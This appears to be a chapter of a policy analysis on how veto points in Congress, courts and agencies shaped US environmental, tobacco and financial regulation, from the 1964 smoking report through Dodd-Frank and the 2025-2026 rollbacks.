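
The biggest change came in 2026, when the EPA repealed its formal 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the basis for its climate rules. Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026) lists the repeal among the year's main events so far, along with the rollback of limits on ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. The Clean Air Act remained in force, but the agency now said it had neither the authority nor the duty to use the act to regulate emissions from cars.

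President Trump has also used a provision of the act that lets a president exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollution for two years at a time if the necessary technology is unavailable and national security requires the exemption. No earlier president had used this power. In April 2025 Trump exempted dozens of coal plants from a tightened standard for mercury and other metals, and he later granted similar exemptions to chemical plants and other facilities. The EPA also cut its staff from about 16,000 to about 12,400 in the first half of 2025, which leaves fewer people to write rules or inspect factories.

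A third method used Congress but avoided the filibuster. California needs a federal waiver to set stricter emission limits for cars than the national ones. In 2025 the EPA sent three of these waivers to Congress as if they were new regulations, which both chambers can cancel by simple majority within a limited time. GAO and the Senate's parliamentarian had advised that waivers don't count as regulations, but the Senate voted to cancel them anyway. Budget bills are also exempt from the filibuster, so a simple majority can pass a policy this way and a later one can repeal it. Democrats used a budget bill in 2022 to pass large subsidies for clean energy, and Republicans used another in 2025 to repeal many of them.

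Courts have limited some of the Trump administration's efforts to loosen environmental rules. In 2024 the EPA lowered the permitted average concentration of soot in the air from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The agency's new leaders asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the standard, which would have spared them from writing a replacement. Daly (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*, reports that three judges unanimously refused in June 2026. The administration can still try to change the standard through the normal procedure, but it would have to gather evidence, take public comments and face another lawsuit.

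So the executive has bypassed much of the protection, especially on climate, without repealing the main statutes. A later administration could restore the greenhouse gas finding and stop granting exemptions, but this would take time, during which factories and power plants would keep polluting.

Once an agency has loosened a rule, veto points in Congress protect the looser version. The EPA has repeatedly postponed the deadline for manufacturers to report their use of PFAS, a family of chemicals that hardly break down in the environment. In August 2026, Senate Democrats tried to bring the deadline forward. They lost, and Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican to side with them (Borst 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). If they had won, they would still have needed the House's approval and probably the signature of the president whose agency had ordered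 the delay.

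## Tobacco regulation

In January 1964, the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health officer, reported that smoking causes lung cancer. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act twelve years later, it excluded tobacco from the definition of a chemical substance, so the Act has never applied to it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later estimated that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. Yet until 2009 no federal agency could regulate what manufacturers put in cigarettes.

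### How Congress protected cigarettes

A week after the Surgeon General's report, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, proposed a rule on cigarettes. The final version would have required manufacturers to state on every pack and in every advertisement that smoking may cause death from cancer. Congress asked the commission to wait, and in 1965 passed its own law, which required a milder warning on packs only: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The law barred regulators from requiring any other health statement on packs and, until July 1969, any warning in advertisements.

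Congress had no trouble legislating, so this was not a case of gridlock. It overruled an agency that had gone further than most members wanted. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and legislators from tobacco-growing states held senior committee positions.

As the limit on advertising rules was about to expire, the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials on radio and television. Congress enacted that ban, which took effect in 1971, and strengthened the warning on packs. But it also made the bar on other pack warnings permanent and stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. Even the broadcast ban had some advantages for the industry. Since 1967, stations that ran cigarette commercials had been required to carry anti-smoking messages, and most of those messages disappeared with the commercials.

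Congress also exempted tobacco from the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 and the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972. The Hazardous Substances Act had no clear exemption, so Senator Frank Moss and the American Public Health Association asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to use it against high-tar cigarettes. The commission thought it lacked the power. A federal court disagreed, but Congress removed the power in 1976 before the commission could act. The veto point that mattered for these laws was the drafting stage, where a few words could exempt cigarettes from an agency's authority, and removing those words later required a new statute.

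### The FDA's claim of authority

For decades the FDA held that it could not regulate tobacco unless the seller made medical claims for it. According to the Federalist Society's *Tobacco-Free FDA*, members of Congress introduced 15 bills to give the agency that authority, and none passed. In 1996 the agency reversed itself and decided that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it, which brought them under a law Congress had passed in 1938.

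The FDA's rule banned sales to anyone under 18, kept vending machines out of places that admitted children, and limited most print advertising to black-and-white text, according to LSU Law's *Reading a case closely*, an annotated copy of the Supreme Court's opinion on the rule. Adults could still buy cigarettes. Manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*.

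The majority reasoned that the 1938 law lets a device stay on sale only if it is safe for its intended use. The FDA had itself found cigarettes unsafe, so it would have to ban them if it had authority over them. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 on the assumption that cigarettes would remain on sale, so the majority concluded that it could not have meant the FDA to have this authority. Under this reasoning, further evidence of harm weakened the agency's claim. The dissenting justices thought the law gave the FDA more choice of remedy, including measures short of a ban.

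The majority said that it relied on the laws Congress had passed, not on the bills that had failed.

Congress could have reversed the Court with a new statute, and members of both parties proposed one. But CancerNetwork's *FDA Has No Power to Regulate Tobacco* reported that Senate majority leader Trent Lott, who had great influence over which bills reached a vote, did not think FDA regulation was needed. In 2004 the Senate voted for FDA authority by 78 to 15, but a conference committee dropped it from the final bill. In 2008 the House passed another version by 326 to 102. The Bush administration threatened a veto, and the Senate did not vote on the bill.

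The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act finally became law in June 2009, after a new president took office and the Senate approved it 79 to 17. Philip Morris, the largest manufacturer, supported it, while its competitors complained that limits on advertising would protect the market leader. As with the chemical industry in 2016, reform became easier once a powerful company preferred federal regulation to the status quo.

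### Old cigarettes and new products

The 2009 act set two defaults. Cigarettes on the market on 15 February 2007 could stay there. A new tobacco product needs authorisation, and the FDA must refuse it unless selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Products that are substantially equivalent to older ones have an easier route.

The FDA may set standards for existing cigarettes, but Congress does not allow it to ban cigarettes as a class or reduce their nicotine to zero. When the Biden administration proposed a limit of 0.70 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, manufacturers argued that this was zero in practice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden's Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut*.

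Electronic cigarettes, which heat a nicotine liquid instead of burning tobacco, reached American shops around the cut-off date. On paper they faced a restrictive default, but the FDA did not apply the act to them until 2016. It then let products already on sale stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, and postponed the application deadline to 2022. Paediatricians sued, and a federal judge brought the deadline forward to 2020. In 2019, five million children reported using e-cigarettes, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs FDA in flavored e-cigarette denials* (2025).

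Companies submitted applications for millions of products, and the FDA rejected most of them. By January 2025 it had authorised 34, all tobacco or menthol flavoured, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to ECigarette Regulation*. Some rejected applicants persuaded the Fifth Circuit that the agency had unfairly changed its requirements. In April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, though it sent back to the Fifth Circuit the question of whether the agency's failure to consider the companies' marketing plans had been harmless. Justice Alito also wrote, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) notes, that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest", so past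 leniency did not give sellers a right to more of it.

The ruling confirmed that the FDA could refuse products, but it did not remove those products from shops. Companies that obeyed the law waited years for a decision, while others sold disposable flavoured devices without authorisation. The number of young users fell to 1.63 million in 2024, which suggests that restrictions had some effect. But Congress raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2019 and schools closing during the pandemic may also have contributed.

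In May 2026 the FDA loosened the default with a policy that allows companies to launch certain vapes and nicotine pouches before the agency has fully reviewed them. *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that some officials responsible for enforcement learned of the policy only the night before, and that the agency skipped the required period for public comment. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, 2026) cited current and former officials who thought the policy could bring hundreds more products to market. Paediatricians, health groups and parents have challenged it in court, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*.

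An appeals court has also weakened the restriction. *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reported in August that the court had overturned decisions blocking more than 1.2 million flavoured products, finding that the FDA had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban". In September the FDA (2026) announced that it intended to consider replacing its premarket review rule, partly because of "the widespread development of an illicit and unregulated market".

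There is a serious case for relaxing the act's approval rules. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026), an opinion column, points out that vapes and pouches are far less hazardous than cigarettes but face burdens that cigarettes do not. The act requires the FDA to decide within 180 days, a deadline it routinely misses, and subsidiaries of Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, sued over such delays in September. Reviews by the Cochrane network of medical researchers have found that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do. If slow approval keeps people smoking, the act protects the deadlier product, just as grandfathering can protect more dangerous chemicals.

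Flavours are harder to defend on these grounds because they also attract children. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (June 2026) described an agency memo that raised questions about the first authorisations of fruit-flavoured products. The memo indicated that these products were not significantly better for adult smokers than tobacco-flavoured ones.

### Picture warnings and menthol

In 2009 Congress also ordered the FDA to make cigarette packs carry colour pictures of the effects of smoking, but seventeen years later they still do not have to.

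A federal appeals court struck down the FDA's first warning rule on free-speech grounds in 2012. The FDA did not propose another until 2019 and issued it in 2020. A Texas judge blocked the new rule in 2022, also on free-speech grounds, and the Fifth Circuit reversed him in 2024. He then postponed the rule because it required eleven warnings, only two of which were among the nine listed in the statute. The Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement in August 2026 in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*. Willett (2026) wrote for the court that the agency could adjust the wording but probably could not add warnings.

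A judge in Georgia had meanwhile struck down the same rule because the FDA had not disclosed important data during the comment period. The FDA's appeal is pending, and the agency must win both cases, which rest on unrelated grounds, before the pictures can appear. Until then the old text warnings probably remain in force, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026). Judicial review is the veto point here, and companies can use it repeatedly by raising new legal arguments.

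The effort to ban menthol cigarettes failed inside the executive branch. The 2009 act banned other flavours in cigarettes but left menthol, which makes smoke less harsh, for the FDA to consider. The first Trump administration announced a ban in 2018 and later abandoned it, as FDA Law Blog's *Into the Ashtray* (2025) recounts. In 2022 the Biden administration proposed a ban, which researchers thought could prevent 650,000 early deaths over four decades.

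The agency sent its final version of the rule to the White House for review in October 2023 but never issued it. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) reports that the proposal drew 175,000 comments, 97 per cent of them form letters against the ban. Nearly half the letters used language from campaigns by Altria or Reynolds American, another manufacturer. The administration cited the volume of comments when it postponed the rule indefinitely in April 2024, but electoral politics may explain the decision better. About 80 per cent of Black smokers use menthols, President Biden needed Black voters, and some civil rights groups with industry funding had warned that the ban would lead to biased policing.

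The second Trump administration withdrew the proposed bans on menthol cigarettes and flavored cigars on 21 January 2025. A future administration could revive them, according to Tobacco Law Blog's *FDA Withdraws Proposed Bans on Menthol Cigarettes and Flavored Cigars* (2025), but would have to begin a new rulemaking. Canada and the European Union have banned menthol cigarettes, and California and Massachusetts have banned their sale, according to NACS's *White House Pulls Menthol Cigarette and Flavored Cigar Bans* (2025).

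### Local smoke-free laws and state preemption

Cities and states had also moved ahead of the federal government on smoking in public places. Minnesota restricted it in 1975, and Berkeley, California, followed in 1977. San Luis Obispo, California, banned smoking in all indoor public places, including bars, in 1990. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a national workplace rule in 1994 but dropped it in 2001. By then many local governments had their own rules. More than half the states now ban smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars.

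Campaigners had many separate chances to win, as in the earlier example of five states acting in parallel. When a city adopted restrictions, its neighbours gained evidence about the effects on health and trade. The industry could defeat a federal bill in one committee, but it could not easily send lobbyists to every council meeting.

The tobacco industry turned to state preemption, asking legislatures to take decisions about tobacco rules away from local governments. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, explained in 1995 that the companies could not win locally, where health campaigners were strongest. The preemption bills often looked like health measures because they included a mild restriction, such as non-smoking sections in restaurants. Health groups preferred floor preemption, under which a state sets a minimum and lets towns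 be stricter.

North Carolina's experience in 1993 suggests that preemption stopped rules that local governments wanted. The state legislature passed a preemption law but gave local governments three months to adopt their own rules first, and dozens did. Some might have acted anyway, but the rush is hard to explain without local demand.

In a 2012 study, Mowery, Babb and colleagues compared states that preempt local smoking laws with states that do not. Preemption was associated with fewer local smoking restrictions, fewer workers protected from second-hand smoke, and less support for smoke-free policies among smokers. They adjusted for other differences between states, but states where the tobacco industry is strong may both preempt local laws and have less demand for them.

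The effect on smoking itself is less certain. Siegel and colleagues followed young people in Massachusetts, where towns could make their own rules. They reported in 2008 that those in towns with strong restaurant smoking bans had about 40 per cent lower odds of becoming established smokers. If the bans caused this difference, preemption elsewhere probably led some teenagers to take up smoking. But residents of towns that pass strict bans may already disapprove of smoking more than people in other towns.

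States could reject or undo preemption of local smoking laws. In 1994 Philip Morris backed a California ballot measure that would have replaced strict local laws with a weaker state one, and 71 per cent of voters rejected it. In 2002, 71 per cent of voters in Florida, which had preempted local rules since 1985, approved a ban on smoking in most indoor workplaces. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the number of states that preempted local restrictions in workplaces or restaurants fell from 19 at the end of 2004 to 12 five years later.

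### The settlement of 1998

State governments also used the courts. Mississippi sued the manufacturers in 1994 to recover what it had spent on treating smokers, and most other states followed. In 1997 the companies agreed to a national settlement that included FDA regulation, but it also limited future lawsuits, so it needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain's bill to carry it out became much tougher than the settlement, and the companies campaigned against it. In June 1998, 57 senators voted to end debate on it, three short of the 60 required.

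A filibuster had stopped FDA regulation in 1998, but the states could still pursue their lawsuits without Congress. That November, 46 of them settled with the four largest manufacturers, which promised about $206 billion over 25 years and agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising. The other four states had settled separately. The companies raised their prices by about 45 cents a pack almost immediately, which probably discouraged some smoking.

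The settlement also gave state governments an interest in cigarette sales, because the annual payments fall when sales do. GAO found that between 2000 and 2005 states allocated 3.5 per cent of the money to tobacco control and about 23 per cent to budget shortfalls. In 2003 an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict, and the company warned that it might go bankrupt. More than thirty state attorneys general, who were among the industry's most effective opponents, asked the court to reduce the bond because their states now needed the industry to stay solvent.

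### Countries with fewer veto points

If veto points were the main cause of American delay, governments that can legislate easily should have acted much sooner. The table compares six countries on three measures. The first includes voluntary withdrawals by the industry.

| Country | National authority | Cigarette advertising left television | Picture warnings | Smoke-free bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
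| New Zealand | Concentrated | 1963 | 2008 | 2004 |
| United Kingdom | Concentrated | 1965 | 2008 | 2007 |
| Canada | Concentrated, with strong provinces | 1972 | 2001 | Provincial laws |
| Japan | Concentrated | 1998 | None | 2020, many small bars exempt |
| Germany | Dispersed | 1975 | 2016 | State laws, many with exemptions |
| United States | Dispersed | 1971 | None | State and local laws |

Concentrated authority seems to have helped with picture warnings, except in Japan, but the pattern for television advertising is weak. Britain's record fits the veto point explanation especially poorly. The Royal College of Physicians reported on the dangers of smoking in 1962, two years before the US Surgeon General did, and most British governments since then have had the votes to pass almost any law. Yet they relied mainly on voluntary agreements with the industry until the 1990s, and Parliament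 did not pass a general advertising ban until 2002. Ministers valued the revenue from tobacco duty and worried about losing smokers' votes. In 1997 the Labour government tried to exempt Formula One motor racing from a planned ban on sponsorship, and it later emerged that the sport's head had given the party £1 million. Scotland banned smoking in bars in 2006, a year before England, so creating another legislature may have sped up the smoking ban.

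In *Tobacco Control* (2002), the political scientist Donley Studlar compared Canada with the United States. A Canadian majority government can usually pass its bills, but a 1971 proposal to ban cigarette advertising failed, and Parliament did not pass a ban until 1988. The Canadian Supreme Court struck down much of it in 1995. Studlar found that the two countries still ended up with broadly similar policies, though Canada relied more on national laws and the United States on local ones. Campaigners in each country learned from those in the other.

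In *Global Tobacco Control* (2012), Paul Cairney, Studlar and Hadii Mamudu argue that institutions matter alongside several changes: governments came to treat tobacco as a health problem instead of a source of jobs and revenue, health departments took over from finance and agriculture ministries, and smoking became less common. In veto player terms, the preferences of those in power changed more than their number did.

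Japan fits this account well. Its finance ministry holds more than a third of the shares in Japan Tobacco, and members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party weakened the health ministry's plan for smoke-free restaurants before it passed in 2018. In the United States, which has weaker national laws than many rich countries, adult smoking fell from 42 per cent in 1965 to about 11 per cent in 2023. In France, where the national government controls legislation much more tightly, nearly a quarter of adults still smoked every day in 2023. Taxes, local rules, lawsuits and changing habits can evidently make up for some of what a legislature fails to do.

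Party interests and revenue therefore seem to explain more of the early delay than veto points do, though vetoes account for several later US failures, such as the picture warnings and the 1998 bill. Having few veto players also makes a strict law easier to repeal. New Zealand, which has a single legislative chamber, passed a law in 2022 that would have banned cigarette sales to anyone born after 2008. A new coalition repealed it in February 2024, before the ban took effect. The incoming finance minister had said the extra tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts.

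## Financial regulation

Congress protected cigarettes by exempting them from one statute after another. In 2000 it did much the same for over-the-counter derivatives, which are private contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Two years earlier, an agency had asked whether these derivatives needed more regulation. In a credit default swap, which is one kind, one party collects regular premiums and promises to pay the other if a borrower defaults.

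### How an exemption became a statute

The law on derivatives had once been stricter. In 1974 Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and required contracts that resembled futures, which fix the price of a later sale, to trade on exchanges it supervised. Banks began selling swaps privately in the 1980s. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, explains that swaps served the same purposes as futures, but the CFTC did not move to regulate them. In 1993 it exempted swaps that met four conditions. By 2000 the market met only one of them, that the parties be institutions or very wealthy people. Dealers worried that a court might declare their contracts illegal.

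In May 1998 the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) invited comments on whether the exemption still suited a market that had grown quickly and produced some large losses. Any new restriction would apply only to future contracts, and the agency was also open to loosening its rules. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected the same day. Their *Joint Statement* (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction over these contracts.

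None of the three could veto a CFTC rule, which the commission could adopt by a vote of its own members, so they turned to Congress. The Treasury Department drafted a moratorium that would stop the CFTC from issuing any new rule or policy statement restricting the exempt swaps. The CFTC's chair opposed it before a Senate committee in July (Born 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*). In September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly defaulted on derivatives with a face value of $1.25 trillion, built up on less than $5 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue by fourteen of the fund's trading partners. A few weeks later Congress passed a six-month moratorium as part of a spending bill, according to POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*.

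Divided jurisdiction made the CFTC easier to stop, because the other regulators could present a policy dispute as one about who was in charge. Jickling reports that disagreements among regulators had also hindered Congress's earlier attempts to settle who should oversee swaps. These disagreements ended after Born left the CFTC in 1999. That November all four agencies recommended that Congress exclude most swaps from the law, and in December 2000 the Commodity Futures Modernization Act did so. The Act also overrode state gambling laws that might have made some of the contracts illegal.

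Before the Act, a majority of the CFTC's members could have narrowed the exemption. Afterwards, anyone who wanted to regulate swaps needed the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. Congress had created this permissive default through legislation rather than gridlock, but gridlock could now keep it in place.

Rubin later testified that he had agreed with Born but that the industry's opposition was insurmountable, according to the FCIC's *Securitization and Derivatives*, a chapter of the official inquiry into the financial crisis. If he was right about the opposition, the industry had something close to a veto. But he testified after the crash, when few people wanted to be associated with deregulation, and his account fits poorly with his 1998 statement. Greenspan's opposition is easier to explain, because he had argued publicly for years that markets regulate themselves.

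### Seven times larger by 2008

Between 2000 and mid-2008 the face value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide rose from $95 trillion to $684 trillion, according to Fortune's *Derivatives* (2009). Face value is the sum used to calculate payments and greatly overstates what the parties could lose. In 1998 the CFTC cited an estimate that the contracts' market value was about 3 per cent of their face value.

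The boom is weaker evidence against the 2000 Act than it looks. Growth during the boom was about 30 per cent a year, whereas the CFTC's figures for interest-rate and currency contracts imply about 45 per cent a year between the end of 1994 and mid-1997. The two sets of figures cover different contracts, and smaller markets can grow quickly more easily, but swaps were clearly spreading fast before Congress acted.

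The Act probably had more effect on what dealers could do without oversight. Born (2011), in *Foreword*, describes how the insurer American International Group (AIG) sold $79 billion of credit default swaps on risky mortgage securities without setting aside reserves or hedging against losses. When the securities lost value, the government committed more than $180 billion to keep AIG from collapsing. A rule on reserves might have prevented this. But credit default swaps were a small part of the market in 1998, and the CFTC had not proposed such a rule, so it is unclear whether it would have written one in time.

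### When states lost the power to restrict mortgages

Better causal evidence comes from mortgages. In 1999 North Carolina passed a law against predatory lending, and by 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had strong laws of this kind. Many limited penalties for repaying a loan early, or required lenders to check that borrowers could afford the payments. In February 2004, without a vote in Congress, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, issued a regulation that exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most state mortgage laws.

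Independent mortgage companies still had to obey the state laws, so Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, compared them with national banks, in states with and without strong laws, before and after the decision. Their sample contained about 1.1 million risky mortgages made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors. They measured whether each borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and adjusted for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other factors.

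Before the OCC's decision, fixed-rate refinancing loans from national banks had 35 per cent lower odds of default in states with strong laws than in states without them. Afterwards, the odds were 14 per cent lower. Part of this change also occurred among independent companies, and subtracting that part leaves a 20 per cent increase in the odds for national banks' loans. If 12 per cent of these loans would otherwise have defaulted, this increase would raise the share to about 14 per cent.

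In the earlier version of the paper, the effect on adjustable-rate refinancing loans was close to zero, and loans for buying a home showed no relative increase. Ding and colleagues suggest that many state laws covered refinancing more strictly than purchases, so the banks gained less freedom in the purchase market. The published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), instead found the most robust results for adjustable-rate refinancing. Both versions indicate that preemption raised the risk of default, but the 20 per cent figure deserves little weight.

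Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2019), in *Partial deregulation and competition*, studied loan terms rather than loan defaults. They compared national banks in states with predatory-lending laws with those in states without them. After the OCC's decision, national banks in the states with these laws made significantly more loans with penalties for early repayment, which the laws had restricted.

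In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors responded by offering more loans that postponed repayment of principal and by attracting borrowers with low introductory rates. The state laws did not restrict these features. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, also lists adjustable rates and interest-only payments among these responses.

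Ding and colleagues used independent companies to estimate what would have happened without preemption. If preemption pushed those companies into riskier lending too, the comparison understates preemption's effect. This may help explain why the 2010 paper found so little effect among adjustable-rate loans.

The studies have other weaknesses. Ding and colleagues could include only loans that were still active in December 2006, so they missed borrowers who had already lost their homes. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the decision, and national banks bought independent lenders, so part of the measured change may come from risky lenders moving into the exempt group. Preemption would still have caused that part of the change, but not by leading existing banks to lower their standards. The studies also can't rule out that the housing boom affected national banks in strict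 states differently from their competitors.

These results also do not show how much of the national crisis came from preemption. Di Maggio and Kermani (2015) used the same decision to study local economies in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*. In states with predatory-lending laws, preemption raised annual lending by about 11 per cent in the counties where national banks were most prominent, relative to those where they were least prominent. House prices and employment there rose faster and then fell more sharply. But risky lending also boomed in states with no strong law to preempt.

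Together, the studies are better evidence for the freeze claim than most of the evidence on chemicals or tobacco, because one decision removed the states' power over some lenders but not others nearby. They support a narrow version of the claim. The states had been acting in parallel, and when a federal agency took away their power over national banks, those banks sold more of what the states had restricted.

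### Choosing a regulator

Although there were many regulators, a lender could often choose its supervisor by choosing its charter, so it needed only one agency's approval. Sah and Stiglitz call a system in which one approval is enough a polyarchy. The most lenient agency therefore set the standard. Greenspan praised this arrangement in 1994 because the threat of losing banks discouraged regulators from being too strict. Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2006, partly because it considered that agency less intrusive than the Federal Reserve.

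The Federal Reserve could have set a national standard for mortgages on its own, but regulators' beliefs, rather than a veto, kept the default rules permissive. Born points out that a 1994 law gave the Fed authority over the terms of loans from every lender, and that its own staff had warned it about deteriorating standards. It did not adopt strong rules until July 2008, after the boom had ended. Scott Alvarez, its general counsel, attributed the inaction to a "mind-set" that the market should police itself.

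### The crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Congress approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system less than three weeks later, but took almost two years to reform it through the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010.

The Act reversed both of the earlier decisions. Most standardised swaps now had to go through clearing houses, which stand between the two parties and collect collateral from each. Dealers also had to report their trades. A new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over regulating mortgages and other household credit. The OCC could no longer override state consumer laws wholesale, and states could protect borrowers more strictly than the bureau did, an arrangement called floor preemption. DeBold observes that the mortgage provisions mostly repeat protections that many states already had.

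Dodd-Frank only partly fits the theory that a sudden shock breaks gridlock because it harms everyone. No House Republican voted for the original bill in December 2009, after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, and only three Republican senators voted for the final one, which passed the Senate 60 to 39. The Democrats' gains in the 2008 elections therefore mattered at least as much as any change of mind among the Act's opponents. The three Republicans also had a strong bargaining position. To keep the vote of Scott Brown of Massachusetts, negotiators dropped a $19 billion charge on large financial firms that would have paid for the reforms.

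In *Political Bubbles*, McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2012) place this episode in a longer history, arguing that financial bubbles tend to come with political ones, in which beliefs, institutions and interests encourage risky behaviour when government ought to restrain it. The same forces then weaken the response to the crash, partly because power in Washington is so widely divided that opponents can delay reform until public anger fades.

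Keith Hennessey, a Republican member of the inquiry into the crisis, had already raised an objection that applies to the book. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey*, Hennessey (2011) asked how the financial industry's influence in Washington could explain why similar institutions failed in Britain, Germany, Iceland, Ireland and several other countries. Spain, Australia and Britain also had housing bubbles, despite very different systems of mortgage finance.

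Britain is especially hard to explain by veto points, because its government had a large majority and a single financial regulator but still chose light regulation. Hennessey's objection is weaker against the evidence on preemption, which compares American lenders facing the same world economy. It also leaves open whether divided power weakened the American response after the crash. The early part of the political bubble seems to have resulted more from beliefs and interests than from institutions, since Congress deregulated derivatives with little difficulty and the Federal Reserve could have regulated mortgages without anyone's permission.

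### Writing the rules

Dodd-Frank left hundreds of rules for agencies to write, and much of the old default stayed in place until they wrote them. In July 2012 the law firm Davis Polk counted 221 deadlines that had passed, and the agencies had missed 140 of them. By July 2015 they had issued final rules for 192 of the 271 then due. Born had warned in 2011 that supporters of self-regulation were campaigning against the new rules with the same arguments they had used before the crisis.

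When the law required several agencies to write a rule together, each could veto it, and these rules took especially long. Five agencies finished the Volcker rule, which stops banks from speculating with their own money, in December 2013, about two years late. Six had to agree on limits to bonuses that reward bankers for taking excessive risks. Regulators proposed versions in 2011, 2016 and 2024, but had not adopted one by 2025.

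Courts were a further obstacle. Dodd-Frank authorised the SEC to let shareholders nominate candidates for a company's board using the company's own voting papers. The SEC's rule gave this right to investors who had held at least 3 per cent of the votes for three years. The federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down in July 2011 in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*, holding that the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically" framed the rule's costs and benefits and had failed to assess its economic effects as an earlier law required. As with asbestos, the agency had clear power to act but could not meet the burden of proof.

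The SEC did not appeal, and agencies spent more time on economic analysis in later rules. In 2012 another court threw out the CFTC's limits on commodity speculation, and the CFTC did not adopt a replacement until 2020. Even without the SEC's rule, shareholders pressed companies one at a time to accept outside nominations, and by the end of 2018 about 70 per cent of the S&P 500 had done so.

### How much gridlock protected

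If veto points protect existing law, they should have made Dodd-Frank hard to repeal, and to a large extent they did. In June 2017 the House voted 233 to 186 for a bill that would have abolished the Volcker rule and stripped the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau of much of its power. Republicans also controlled the Senate and the presidency, but they lacked the sixty Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and the Senate never took up the bill.

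A narrower law passed in May 2018 with support from both parties. Dodd-Frank had automatically applied its stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The new law raised that threshold to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply the standards to banks above $100 billion. It also exempted most small banks from the Volcker rule. The consumer bureau and the rules on derivatives survived, so the change was about as modest as the pivotal politics model predicts.

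A modest change could still matter. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review largely blamed the bank's managers, but also found that the lighter standards the Fed had adopted after the 2018 law had made supervision less effective. Supervisors had known about many of the bank's weaknesses but had been slow to act, so the old threshold might not have saved it.

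The derivatives reforms have lasted better. By June 2018 clearing houses handled about 76 per cent of interest-rate derivatives and 54 per cent of credit default swaps worldwide, according to Finadium's *BIS says notional of OTC derivatives increases to $595 trillion*. Dodd-Frank was only partly responsible, because other countries had adopted similar rules and banks had begun using clearing houses before the law required it. However, Miller (2025), in *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, cites a finding that sudden demands for collateral have pushed some traders back towards private contracts.

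The consumer bureau was much easier to weaken, because it needs staff to do its work. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will. In February 2025 the Trump administration's acting director, Russell Vought, told employees to stop nearly all work, and the bureau began dropping lawsuits against financial companies. In April it tried to cut its staff from about 1,700 to about 200.

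Congress helped without needing sixty votes in the Senate. It cancelled the bureau's limit on overdraft fees under the procedure it also used against California's car-emission waivers. In July 2025 a budget law cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half, from 12 to 6.5 per cent of the Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

Courts slowed the dismantling. A federal judge blocked the mass dismissals, an appeals panel sided with the administration in August 2025, and the full appeals court set that decision aside in December. The administration also argued in November that the bureau could not lawfully draw money while the Federal Reserve was running at a loss. The judge rejected this, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million to keep the bureau running.

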